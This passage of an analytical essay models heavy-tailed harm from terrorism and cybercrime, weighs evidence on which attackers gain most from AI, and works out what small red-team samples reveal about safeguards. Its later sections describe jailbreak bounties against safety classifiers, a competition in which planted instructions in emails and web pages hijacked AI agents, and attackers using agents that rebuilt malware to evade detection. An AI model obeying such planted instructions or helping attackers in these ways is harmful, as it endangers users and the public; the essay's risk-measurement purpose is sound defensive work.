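With the highest threshold, ξ is slightly negative, which implies that no attack could kill more than about 3,300 people. That limit comes from only 33 attacks, and the interval for ξ runs from −0.45 to 0.25, so the data are also compatible with no limit. But Reich and Porter's checks suggest that ten deaths is too low a threshold for their curve and that a higher one fits the largest attacks better. They also doubt that 853 past attacks are comparable to 9/11. They compare the problem to rainfall in the southern United States, where thunderstorms produce most of the rain but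 tropical storms produce most of the extremes, so data on thunderstorms may be a poor guide to tropical storms.

9/11 happened, which is some evidence against a curve that gives it almost no chance. Reich and Porter could answer that 9/11, like the tropical storms, came from a different process. But then we can't estimate its probability from the record of smaller attacks.

Mohler objected to how Clauset and Woodard chose the threshold. Their method minimises the gap between the data and the fitted curve in the share of attacks above a given size. Both shares are small for the largest attacks, so the gap is small even if the curve describes those attacks badly, and the method mostly fits the mid-sized ones. For attacks with explosives, the curve fitted the 40 to 50 deadliest poorly. When Mohler let the exponent change at 80 deaths, the estimated chance of an explosive attack the size of 9/11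 fell from 37% to about 4%.

He also calculated that the original curve gives a 5% chance that the worst attack in the record kills at least 12,000 people and a 1% chance that it kills at least 37,000. This seems implausible for attacks with guns and knives. Schoenberg suggested a tapered Pareto, which seismologists use for earthquakes. It follows a power law at first and then falls away exponentially. With that curve, 9/11 might be an outlier after all.

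Critics also dispute the assumptions that attacks are independent and that conditions stay the same. One attack often leads to others within weeks or months, much as earthquakes have aftershocks. Gill argued that the forty years of records span several eras of terrorism, because home-grown groups declined in western Europe and Chechen groups began attacking after the Soviet Union collapsed. The records also leave out attacks that terrorists cancelled.

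White used assassinations of American presidents to illustrate the danger of forecasting from the past when conditions change. No president had been assassinated before 1865, so someone forecasting from past cases in 1864 would have expected none in the next forty years, but there were three. Someone forecasting in 1902 from the previous forty years would have expected about five in the twentieth century, and there was one.

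These objections matter more for forecasting than for describing the past. Clauset and Woodard put 9/11 back into the data and forecast the chance of another attack of that size in 2012–2021. The chance was 4–12% with about 400 deadly attacks a year, 19–46% with 2,000, and 64–94% with 10,000. The number of attacks therefore mattered even more than the choice of curve, and extreme value theory doesn't predict that number. Mohler's model of attack rates supported the middle scenario.

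The published intervals may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang tested the same bootstrap on simulated data, where they knew the true chance of a catastrophe. The 90% intervals contained it about 90% of the time in four of the six set-ups, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two.

In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard gave two reasons to prefer the power law. It was the only one of the curves with a published mechanism that could produce large terrorist attacks. It is also simple, whereas flexible curves can start to fit random noise as the threshold rises and fewer events remain. They acknowledged that changing the threshold changes the number of events, and that there is no clear statistical way to compare fits to different amounts of data.

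A preference for simple models is a good reason to distrust a curve fitted to 33 attacks. It is a weaker reply to Mohler, because a simple curve that doesn't fit the 40 or 50 deadliest attacks is a poor basis for predicting deadlier ones. The claim about mechanisms is weaker still, since Clauset and Woodard say researchers were still debating which mechanism, if any, was correct. The exchange supports the conclusion that 9/11 wasn't obviously a freak event, but 11–35% is too narrow a range to reflect the uncertainty about its probability.

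### Whether the tail belongs to the actors

A heavy tail for attacks could arise because a few groups are far more dangerous than the rest, or because every group's attacks come from the same heavy-tailed distribution and luck decides which group carries out the worst one. Clauset and Gleditsch (2009), in *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, tested these explanations using attacks by 910 groups between 1968 and 2008.

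Groups attacked more often as they gained experience. The median gap before the next attack was 124 days after a group's first attack, 35 days by the 12th and 21 days by the 25th. Clauset and Gleditsch attribute this mainly to recruitment, because a larger group can run more cells at once.

Attacks did not get deadlier as groups gained experience. A group's first deadly attack killed 6.7 people on average, compared with 5.1 for deadly attacks by groups that had already carried out more than a hundred. The correlation between experience and deaths per attack was −0.024, which is not significantly different from zero. Among the 80 groups with a size estimate and at least two deadly attacks, larger groups attacked more often, but their worst attacks were not significantly deadlier once the analysis adjusted for the number and pace of their attacks.

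In a further analysis of 167 groups, those with more attacks had somewhat deadlier worst attacks. Most of this difference could be due to chance, because a group that attacks more often has more opportunities for an unusually deadly result. With α = 1.4, ten times as many attacks typically make the worst one about five times as deadly, even if the group's skill stays the same.

Clauset and Gleditsch conclude that large attacks are as likely to come from small groups as from large ones. This is true of any single attack, but groups that attack more often are still more likely to carry out a large attack at some point. Under the fitted power law, about 0.3% of deadly attacks kill at least a hundred people. A group that carries out one deadly attack therefore has a 0.3% chance of killing that many, while a group that carries out a hundred has a 26% chance of doing so at least once.

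This is evidence against a simple version of the claim that greater capability makes attacks more severe. In the earlier example of attacks with many steps, experts caused nearly all the largest attacks because each completed step doubled the damage. If terrorism worked like that, and if larger and more experienced groups were more skilled, their attacks should have been deadlier on average.

However, a group's size and experience are crude measures of its capability. By size, a militia with thousands of poorly trained fighters ranks above a cell of five microbiologists. The severity comparison also covers only attacks that killed someone, so it can't show whether skill affects the chance of success. If experts succeeded in 90% of their attempts and novices in 10%, but their successful attacks killed equally many people, the data would show no link between skill and deaths per attack, even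 though an expert's attempt would kill nine times as many people on average.

Most of these attacks used weapons that many groups could obtain, and the death toll from a bomb may depend more on how crowded the target is than on who built it, so the finding may not apply to a weapon that only a few people could make. At least for ordinary terrorism, a model should let capability affect the number of attempts and their chance of success, but should not assume that it also raises severity without separate evidence.

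Clauset and Gleditsch also argue that terrorism can't be mass-produced, because people have to plan each attack. They expected this limit to apply even to cyberterrorism unless general artificial intelligence advanced. AI agents that can plan and carry out long tasks are an advance of that kind, so a group's size may limit its attacks less tightly than it did in these data.

### Tails of cyber losses

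Published estimates give cyber losses even heavier tails than terrorism, but they differ on whether the mean loss is finite. Malavasi and colleagues applied the Hill estimator to losses from 2008 to 2020 in Advisen's commercial database. For most types of incident and most industries, the estimated α was below 0.5, which implies an infinite mean.

The Hill estimator can give such low values even when the mean is finite. For a lognormal distribution whose mean is 38 times its median, as in the data on malicious breaches described earlier, the estimate depends on how many of the largest events the analyst includes. This is true even with enough observations to eliminate sampling error.

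| Events included | Hill estimate of α |
|---|---|
| Largest 50% | 0.46 |
| Largest 10% | 0.78 |
| Largest 1% | 1.09 |
| Largest 0.1% | 1.34 |

An analyst who used half the data would set the threshold far too low and conclude that the mean was infinite. Malavasi and colleagues summarise estimates over a range of thresholds, so low thresholds could explain part of their result. The true mean could still be infinite, since a real power law with α below 1 could produce the same low estimates of α.

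French police data suggest the opposite. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) analysed 60,985 losses that victims had reported to the Gendarmerie, which polices mostly rural and suburban areas. Its algorithm chose a threshold of about €10,000 and estimated α at 1.24, with an interval from 1.21 to 1.26. This implies a finite mean but an infinite variance, and the largest 1% of losses above the threshold would make up about 41% of the total above it.

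A cross-check with the Hill estimator was less reassuring because it gave an α of about 1.04, with an interval from 0.73 to 1.82 that includes values for which the mean is infinite.

The two datasets also cover different victims. One covers individuals and small businesses, who can't lose more than they have or can borrow. The other, from Advisen, collects public reports of incidents at organisations, including very large ones. Mixing organisations of very different sizes can produce a heavy tail even if each faces a modest range of losses. So neither value of α describes cybercrime in general.

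Stolen records have a still heavier tail. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, studied American breaches of more than 10,000 personal records from 2005 to September 2017. For breaches by outside hackers, α fell from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015. Each estimate came from 50 breaches, so its standard error was about 14%. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole change. The frequency of hacks of more than a million records also grew by about 19% a year, compared with 8% for hacks of more than 10,000.

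A count of records is not a measure of harm, because large breaches cost less per record. If cost grows as the number of records to the power b, the tail exponent for cost is α/b. Wheatley and colleagues cite one estimate of 0.76 for b, from breaches of moderate size, and another of 0.3, from data that include larger ones. With α = 0.35 for records, the exponent for cost is 0.46 in one case and 1.17 in the other. The mean cost is therefore infinite or finite depending on how cost rises with size, which is itself poorly known. (This ignores the large variation in cost between breaches of the same size.)

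All three datasets of cyber losses end by 2020, before criminals had access to today's AI models, so any of these exponents could have changed since.

### Where the tail stops

No breach can expose more records than the largest database holds. Wheatley and colleagues found that a plain Pareto overstated the largest hacks and that a truncated Pareto, which stops at a maximum size m, fitted significantly better. Above a threshold u, it has the form

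P(X > x) = (x^(−α) − m^(−α)) / (u^(−α) − m^(−α))

A lognormal fitted about equally well, and the data could not distinguish between them.

The mean of a truncated Pareto with α below 1 depends heavily on the maximum, as in the earlier example of losses with a cut-off. The figures below are for α = 0.35 and a threshold of 10,000 records.

| Largest possible breach | Median breach | Mean breach |
|---|---|---|
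| 1 billion records | about 70,000 | 10 million |
| 10 billion records | about 70,000 | 43 million |
| 100 billion records | about 70,000 | 192 million |

Wheatley and colleagues used a maximum of 10 billion records per breach for forecasting. With that maximum, about 1% of breaches expose more than a billion records each, and these breaches account for 78% of all records exposed. A few events therefore cause most of the damage, and the best way to estimate the total may be to find out how large the biggest databases are.

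Wheatley and colleagues forecast a median of about 0.5 billion hacked records in the United States for the second half of 2018, with a 5% chance of more than 7 billion. They later reported that the actual total was close to the median. This supports their median but hardly tests the tail, because a model with a much lower chance of an enormous breach could have had the same median.

The maximum matters far less when α is above 1. If the power law for terrorism with α = 1.4 held for attacks of any size, attacks that killed more than a million people would contribute only about 1% of the expected deaths from attacks that kill at least ten. The chance of at least one such attack in forty years would be about one in 10,000.

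That figure is weak evidence that a pandemic attack is unlikely, because it extends a curve fitted mostly to bombs, guns and fires, which can kill only people near the attack. A contagious pathogen can spread around the world. When Clauset and Woodard fitted chemical and biological attacks separately, they estimated a 2.3% historical chance of an attack as large as 9/11, with an interval from 0 to 8.5%. An attack that killed a million people would be more than 360 times as large as 9/11.

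## Which attackers gain most from AI

If AI helps some attackers more than others, the tails of the attack and loss distributions will no longer have the shape fitted to past data. AI might bring novices closer to expert level, multiply what experts can do, or make attacks cheaper for everyone equally.

Suppose 990 novices each cause $10,000 of expected harm a year and ten experts each cause $1 million. The table shows what happens if AI multiplies the harm from one or both groups by ten.

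| Effect of AI | Harm by novices | Harm by experts | Experts' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $9.9 million | $10 million | 50% |
| Lifts novices | $99 million | $10 million | 9% |
| Multiplies experts | $9.9 million | $100 million | 91% |
| Helps everyone alike | $99 million | $100 million | 50% |

Total harm is about $110 million whether AI helps only the novices or only the experts, so even an accurate measure of the overall rise doesn't show which group to guard against. Cheaper attacks may also attract newcomers, most of them novices. If AI helps everyone equally and 10,000 new novices each cause $100,000 of harm, the experts' share of total harm falls from 50% to about 8%.

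The Pareto formula gives a similar result for a whole population. Suppose AI turns a harm of x times the minimum into x^b times the minimum. The chance that a harm exceeds y times the minimum is then y^(−α/b), so the new tail exponent is α/b. If b is 1, everyone gains in the same proportion and concentration stays the same. If α starts at 1.5, the top 1% of actors cause 22% of the harm. Setting b to 1.25 lowers the exponent to 1.2 and raises their share to 46%, while setting b to 0.75 raises the exponent to 2 and cuts their share to 10%.

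### Where ability and motive overlap

In the first example, making novices more capable spreads the harm across more attackers because all 990 of them already want to attack, which is a reasonable assumption for fraud. Hardly anyone wants to commit mass murder, so giving many more people the ability would add very few attackers, but each could do enormous damage. The same kind of uplift could therefore enlarge the body of the harm distribution for fraud and thicken the tail for mass killing.

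Take 100 million people, of whom 1 in 100,000 is capable of a catastrophic attack and 1 in a million is willing to carry one out. That makes 1,000 capable people and 100 willing ones. If ability and willingness are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is

100,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.001

If AI makes 1 in 1,000 people capable, the expected number rises a hundredfold, to 0.1, and the chance of at least one such person rises from 0.1% to about 10%.

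Now suppose, in line with Amodei's suspicion, that capable people had been ten times less willing than everyone else. The expected number before AI would then have been 0.0001. The 99,000 newly capable people are as willing as the general population, so they raise it to about 0.1, a nearly thousandfold increase.

The general formula is

rise = 1 + (k − 1) × s/r

where k is how many times as many people are capable, r is how willing the people who were already capable are compared with the whole population, and s is the same figure for the newly capable. Here k is 100.

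| Already capable people (r) | Newly capable people (s) | Expected number before | Expected number after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As willing as average | As willing as average | 0.001 | 0.1 | 100 times |
| Ten times less willing | As willing as average | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 991 times |
| Ten times less willing | Ten times less willing | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 times |
| Ten times more willing | As willing as average | 0.01 | 0.11 | 11 times |

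The thousandfold and hundredfold rises lead to the same danger, about 0.1 people. The thousandfold rise sounds much worse only because the world was safer before it.

The thousandfold figure also depends on who becomes capable. If AI helps only people with scientific training, they may have the same careers and temperaments as existing experts, in which case the rise is again a hundredfold, from a lower starting point. The last row covers the case where people who want to attack had already worked to gain the ability, as Aum Shinrikyo did by recruiting trained scientists. In that case, AI would add much less to the danger.

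The calculation also makes several simplifications:

- AI doesn't change how many people are willing.
- Ability is all or nothing. If AI removes nine of ten obstacles and the tenth still stops everyone, the number of capable people doesn't change.
- People act alone. A willing person who can hire or deceive a capable one doesn't need to be capable.
- Nothing stops a person who is both willing and able. If only one such person in ten ever tried, the expected number of attackers would be 0.01 instead of 0.1.

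All the rates are invented, and the result is very sensitive to them. Among five billion adults, the same rates would give 0.05 people before AI and five afterwards, so at least one such person would almost certainly exist. If only one in a billion were willing, the figure after AI would be 0.005. Trials can measure how many more people AI makes capable, but not how many are willing.

### Uplift trials in biology

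An uplift trial gives some people access to AI, gives others only the internet, and compares how well they do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public uplift trial in a physical laboratory. Earlier laboratory studies had at most ten participants or were short. This one tested 153 randomly assigned novices on a series of synthetic biology tasks, using skills that could be applied to medicine or weapons.

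Four of the 77 novices with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

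So the trial gives no sign that mid-2025 models turned novices into experts, but it can't rule out a considerable effect. Only nine people finished, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters to nearly tripling it. Small gains could also compound across the steps of an attack. If an attack needed five independent steps and AI made each one 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole attack would be about five times as likely to succeed. At the top of the interval, the increase would be about 120-fold, provided the original chances were low enough to allow it. At the bottom, AI would cut the whole attack's chance of success by more than three quarters.

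Novices gained much more when they worked at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems. Ten had no scientific background and answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. The other 47 had a technical background and could program, and each of them typically did one long coding task. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't getting the most out of the models.

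The two results are compatible. A model can supply the answer to a written problem, but a laboratory novice still has to do the work by hand and notice when something has gone wrong. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which discusses how to design such trials, predicts failures where AI, people and equipment have to work together. It also says recruiting a truly representative group of participants is "probably impossible". Volunteers may be less determined than a terrorist, who could also have months to practise or skilled people to ask.

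The laboratory result is also dated. Anthropic says its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give the same assurance about its current models.

Neither trial tested experts with AI, so we can't tell from them whether novices or experts gain more. A trial would need to test both novices and experts, each with and without AI. Even then, the answer could depend on how we measure the gain. If AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 10% and experts' from 50% to 75%, novices would gain more in proportion, but experts would gain more in percentage points. We need the proportional gains to work out how the experts' share of the harm changes, and the percentage-point gains to work out how many extra successes to expect per attempt.

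### A single novice in cyber security

Evidence of this kind is weaker in cyber security. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one newcomer to capture-the-flag contests, in which players solve hacking puzzles. It compared the results the newcomer got using an AI agent with those of people in a national contest who had no agents. The AI seemed to help the newcomer think about strategy early on instead of getting lost in details.

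The case had one participant and no control group, so we can't calculate a meaningful confidence interval. The participant was also a skilled IT professional, which makes the case weak evidence about people who have never worked with computer systems. Most of what we know about uplift in hacking therefore comes from real attacks.

### The attackers in Anthropic's report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The actors included suspected state hackers, criminals, spyware vendors, propaganda institutions and individuals with political motives. Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and looks at speed, scale and depth. It doesn't give a number for the total uplift in each case.

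| Actor | What the actor did with AI | Evidence of earlier skill |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage operator | Targeted more than 20 organisations, with agents that rebuilt malware when security software detected it | Links to an established state hacking group |
| Chinese-speaking hacking team | Targeted about 50 organisations and found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month | Two members were computing students, one with an internship at a security company |
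| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime collective | Took more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 corporate systems in about 34 hours | The collective was known for large data thefts |
| Lone French-speaking political hacker | Gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets | Unclear |
| Chinese dating-app studio | Ran 4,700 fake personas that talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks | Could build and publish apps |

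News coverage of such reports has tended to emphasise how AI helps weak attackers, as in CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* and Townsend's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026). Anthropic says that intent now distinguishes state hackers from criminals more than sophistication does. But small actors aren't necessarily unskilled. The political hacker did alone what would once have taken a team, which could mean that AI gave a novice new abilities or that it let a skilled hacker do more work.

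The ShinyHunters cases are the best sign that AI makes novices more capable. Anthropic says such operators often set a general goal, let the AI work out how to reach it, and may not understand the systems they are breaking into. The Russian operator, by contrast, was already skilled and used AI to work faster.

Much of the report is consistent with AI making attacks easier for attackers in general. The attackers mostly used familiar methods such as phishing and stolen passwords. Anthropic argues that automation reduces the skill and labour each campaign needs while leaving the possible gain largely unchanged, so more targets become worth attacking, as in the earlier example of scammers and poorer victims. Anthropic also warns that more automation doesn't necessarily mean more harm, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

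An influence campaign can publish a lot and still have little effect. One French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, and most of those that Anthropic identified attracted little visible engagement. The campaigns with the widest real audiences used state broadcasters. AI made propaganda easier for everyone to produce, but actors who already had an audience seem to have gained most from it.

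The report's five biology cases involve the scientists mentioned earlier, whom Anthropic blocked. In one, a researcher studying bird flu could use only the company's weakest models because its safeguards blocked the work on stronger ones. Anthropic judged that the models helped mainly with clerical tasks. In another, the newer Opus 5 model drafted an entire grant application on pox viruses in about an hour. These cases concern experts becoming more productive and don't show whether AI would help a novice build a weapon. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, biosecurity specialist David Stiefel takes them as clear evidence that people try to misuse AI, but not as evidence of whether a catastrophe is near.

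### Google's automated attack

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) describes what Google believes is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. The system compared software before and after each security update, worked out which flaw had been fixed, and attacked sites that hadn't installed the update (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The targets included French media, entertainment and education websites. Google inferred from comments in the code that the hackers spoke Russian, but it didn't name a group or a state.

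We don't know how skilled these hackers were. Building such a system probably took some skill, but using a finished one may take little, and Google describes the barrier to entry as low. So one expert's work could make many novices more capable attackers. Publicly available attack tools already make this possible, and Google saw hackers use them against an American aerospace organisation and several organisations in Asia.

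The uplift Google saw was mainly in speed. John Hultquist, its chief threat analyst, said the attacks don't depend on "groundbreaking methods" (Mancini, 2026, *Google: "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived"*). In September he had said that all threat actors could be assumed to use AI and to have benefited from it, according to ITPro. If they all benefit in the same proportion, harm rises without becoming more concentrated.

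But more attempts don't always bring more successes. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two serious flaws in October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Otto notes that most didn't work and were probably AI-generated. In August 2026, Google counted 22 zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows of them. The monthly average was 11 earlier in the year and eight in 2025. AI may explain part of this rise, but the count doesn't show who found the flaws or how.

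### Why notable cases mislead

Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. A collection like this will contain impressive attacks whether AI helps most attackers or hardly any. If AI turned one novice in 10,000 into a dangerous hacker and did nothing for the rest, the report would include only that novice.

Google's cases have a different bias. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 report drew on incident-response work by Mandiant, which Google owns, activity on Google's Gemini models, and the group's own research. Victims who never notice an attack, or can't pay for an investigation, are less likely to appear in such a sample. Automated tools also tend to leave obvious traces, so quieter attackers may be underrepresented.

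A larger dataset reduces this problem but does not remove it. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

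The actor's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8% of its variation (0.28²). On its face, this is good evidence that AI has narrowed the gap between novices and experts.

But Guru and colleagues chose these accounts because they had enough detail about what each one did, and selecting accounts this way can hide a real relationship. Suppose 50 of 100 skilled accounts do serious harm, as do 90 of 900 unskilled ones. A company investigates every account that is either skilled or seriously harmful, so its sample contains all 100 skilled accounts but only the 90 unskilled accounts that did serious harm. Unskilled attackers look more dangerous in this sample, because all of them did serious harm and only half of the skilled ones did. Yet across all accounts, unskilled attackers are only a fifth as likely to do serious harm. Real investigations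 aren't this selective, but milder selection could still weaken the correlation.

The risk score can't measure concentration either, because it is capped at 100. The 832 accounts averaged 46.8 points, or about 39,000 in total. Even if the top eight accounts had all scored 100, they would have had only 2% of the total, however much of the harm they caused. The rise from 33% to 56% may partly reflect better detection, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge.

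### What banned accounts could reveal

AI companies could answer much of this question with data they already collect. They would need to publish figures on every account banned for misuse, or on a random sample, instead of a selection of striking cases. For each actor, the useful facts are

- skill before using AI, judged from earlier attacks, training or work
- the number of attempts, and how many succeeded
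- the resulting harm, in money or people affected
- which models the actor used, and when
- all the accounts that belong to the same actor

The last of these matters because one operator of a fake-news network in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts.

Investigators should judge an attacker's earlier skill from evidence outside the conversations with the model, since AI can make a novice's work look expert. They could then follow the same actors before and after a more capable model comes out, because the three possibilities predict different changes.

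| What AI mainly does | Expected change after a more capable model comes out |
|---|---|
| Lifts novices | Success and harm per attempt rise most among actors with little earlier skill |
| Multiplies experts | Success and harm per attempt rise most among actors who were already skilled |
| Lowers costs for all | Actors at every level make more attempts, with little change in success or harm per attempt |

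Real figures of this kind could also replace some of the expert guesses in risk models such as the one by Murray, Quarks and colleagues. The comparison would work best if some users got a new model before others, because criminals' methods and victims' defences also change over time.

Companies would also have to estimate how many actors they miss. Suppose one company bans 200 actors, another bans 150, and 30 are on both lists. The second company has caught 15% of the first company's list. If it catches the same share of all misusers, its 150 bans imply a total of about 1,000. But this assumes the two companies' detections are independent. If skilled actors tend to evade both, the true total would be larger, and these actors' share of the harm is the most uncertain. Actors who run open-weight models on their own computers wouldn't appear on either list.

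Intent would remain difficult to measure. Anthropic observes that openly malicious requests often come from less sophisticated actors, while skilled ones can disguise theirs as legitimate research. Records of banned accounts could therefore make capable people look less willing to do harm than they are, which would bias estimates of r in the ability–motive formula. These records are also unlikely to contain many would-be mass murderers, because at an expected 0.1 per 100 million people, a company with a billion users would have about one.

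## What a small red-team sample can show

Records of banned accounts describe misuse that has already happened. Before releasing a model, a company can use a red team, people or programs that test the model's safeguards by trying to defeat them. If the red team fails, the company still has to work out how much it can infer about real attackers from that failure.

Suppose a red team runs n independent tests and the safeguards hold every time. If each test had a chance p of defeating them, the chance of this clean record would be (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Because ln 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly

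p ≈ 3/n

*Missing data as data* credits this rule to the statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but a thousand tests without a failure can't rule out 3,000 failures in a million uses.

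Medical researchers use the same rule when a drug trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thorough the methods for detecting harm were. Thoroughness matters in AI tests too, because if the person or program grading the outputs misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. The tests must also be independent. If the wording never mattered, a thousand tests made up of 50 requests in 20 wordings each would count as only 50 tests, and the bound would be 6% instead of 0.3%.

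A small red-team exercise is enough to reveal common failures. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people spent about 45 minutes each trying to draw harmful behaviour from a language model. Of their 82 attempts, 52 succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were ambiguous, so the model's safeguards were clearly weak.

### Twenty testers and 5,000 attackers

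The n in the formula can count queries or people, and the two give very different bounds. If 20 testers send 500 queries each and none succeeds, the 10,000 queries give a bound of 0.03% on the success rate of further queries from the same testers. But the sample includes only 20 people, so the bound on the share of similar people who could succeed is about 14%. (The 3/n rule gives 15% because it is slightly too high for small samples.) Among 5,000 attackers, 14% would be about 700 people.

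A small sample can also miss the most skilled people. If n testers are a random sample of attackers, the chance that they include anyone from the most capable 1% is 1 − 0.99^n. This is 18% for 20 testers, and reaching 95% takes 299 testers. A population of 5,000 attackers would include about 50 people from that top 1%.

Some exercises are much larger. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) groups past exercises by size, and its largest category starts at 1,000 people. But 1,000 random testers would still have a 37% chance of including nobody from the top 0.1%, or about five people among 5,000 attackers.

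The effect of sample size depends on how much more harm the best attackers could do. If potential harm follows an exponential distribution, the most capable of n people could typically do about ln n times the average harm, so going from 20 people to 5,000 raises the maximum by ln 250, or about 5.5 times the average. If it follows a Pareto distribution with tail exponent α, the same step multiplies the maximum by 250^(1/α).

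| Distribution of potential harm | Best of 20 | Best of 5,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, average of 1 | 3.0 | 8.5 | 2.8 |
| Pareto, α = 3, minimum of 1 | 2.7 | 17 | 6.3 |
| Pareto, α = 1.5, minimum of 1 | 7.4 | 292 | 40 |
| Pareto, α = 1.1, minimum of 1 | 15 | 2,300 | 150 |

A company could take the worst result from 20 testers and allow a margin of about three times if the tail is exponential, but it would need a margin of 40 times if the tail follows a power law with α = 1.5. Results from 20 testers can't show which tail is right. Even if an analyst applied the Hill estimator to the five worst results and got α = 1.5, margins from about 13 to about 800 times would fall within one standard error.

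Companies try to recruit testers who are better than a random sample. If a company can tell who is in the top 1%, the best of 20 people drawn from that group would typically match the best of 2,000 random attackers. With α = 1.5, the best of 5,000 attackers could then do only 1.8 times as much harm as the best tester, compared with 40 times as much with 20 random testers.

### Results from larger exercises

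*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which Anthropic invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. The test had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and the reward was up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on it (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

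If all 405 people count as tests, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.7%, or 37 people in 5,000. If each hour counts as a test instead, the upper bound is about one success per 1,600 hours, which is a month of full-time work for ten people. Both figures are too optimistic, because some of those invited may have barely tried and a hundred hours of one person's work are not a hundred independent tests.

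One report seemed to succeed at first, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in how they had deployed the safeguards and didn't count it. Excluding it makes sense for a test of the classifiers, the programs that screen what goes into and comes out of the model. But real attackers can also benefit from deployment errors, and counting it as one success among 405 people raises the bound to about 1.2%. The prototype also refused many more requests than later versions did, so its results don't automatically apply to them.

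A public competition gives a better idea of how unequal testers are. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 464 people who tried to hijack AI agents by planting instructions in material the agents would read, such as emails and web pages. Of their 271,588 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models. The conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the conversation so far and faced no separate filters.

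Dziemian and colleagues believe a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. They found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. Four of these groups each came from a single person, including the largest, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A random sample of 20 of the 464 participants would have had a 4% chance of including the person behind the largest group and a 16% chance of including any of the four. The competition didn't measure how much harm each attack would do, so its results can't be used to estimate a tail exponent for harm.

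A red team also learns little about strong safeguards from defeating weak ones. The 44 attacks in the researchers' test set that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to defeat, succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker target, succeeded against Opus 4.5. A red team could therefore collect hundreds of successful attacks without finding one that would work on a well-protected model.

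*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives some evidence that less skilled testing is still useful. It compared attacks assembled by experts with attacks assembled at random by a program from the same set of parts. The experts' attacks succeeded more often against every model. But for the two models that were easiest to defeat, ranking the ten combinations of model and subject by success rate gave nearly the same order for both kinds of attack (a rank correlation of 0.93). Random testing may therefore show where safeguards are weak, even if it understates how weak they are. The comparison can't show what would happen if an expert invented a new part, because both kinds of attack used the same parts.

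Companies can also use AI systems as testers. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) cites evidence that the strongest AI attackers had already matched experienced human red-teamers. It also notes that automated searches with access to a model's internal workings find effective inputs that people often miss. Automation makes it easy to send more queries, but 10,000 runs of one AI attacker are much less varied than attempts by 10,000 people.

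### Forecasting the worst query

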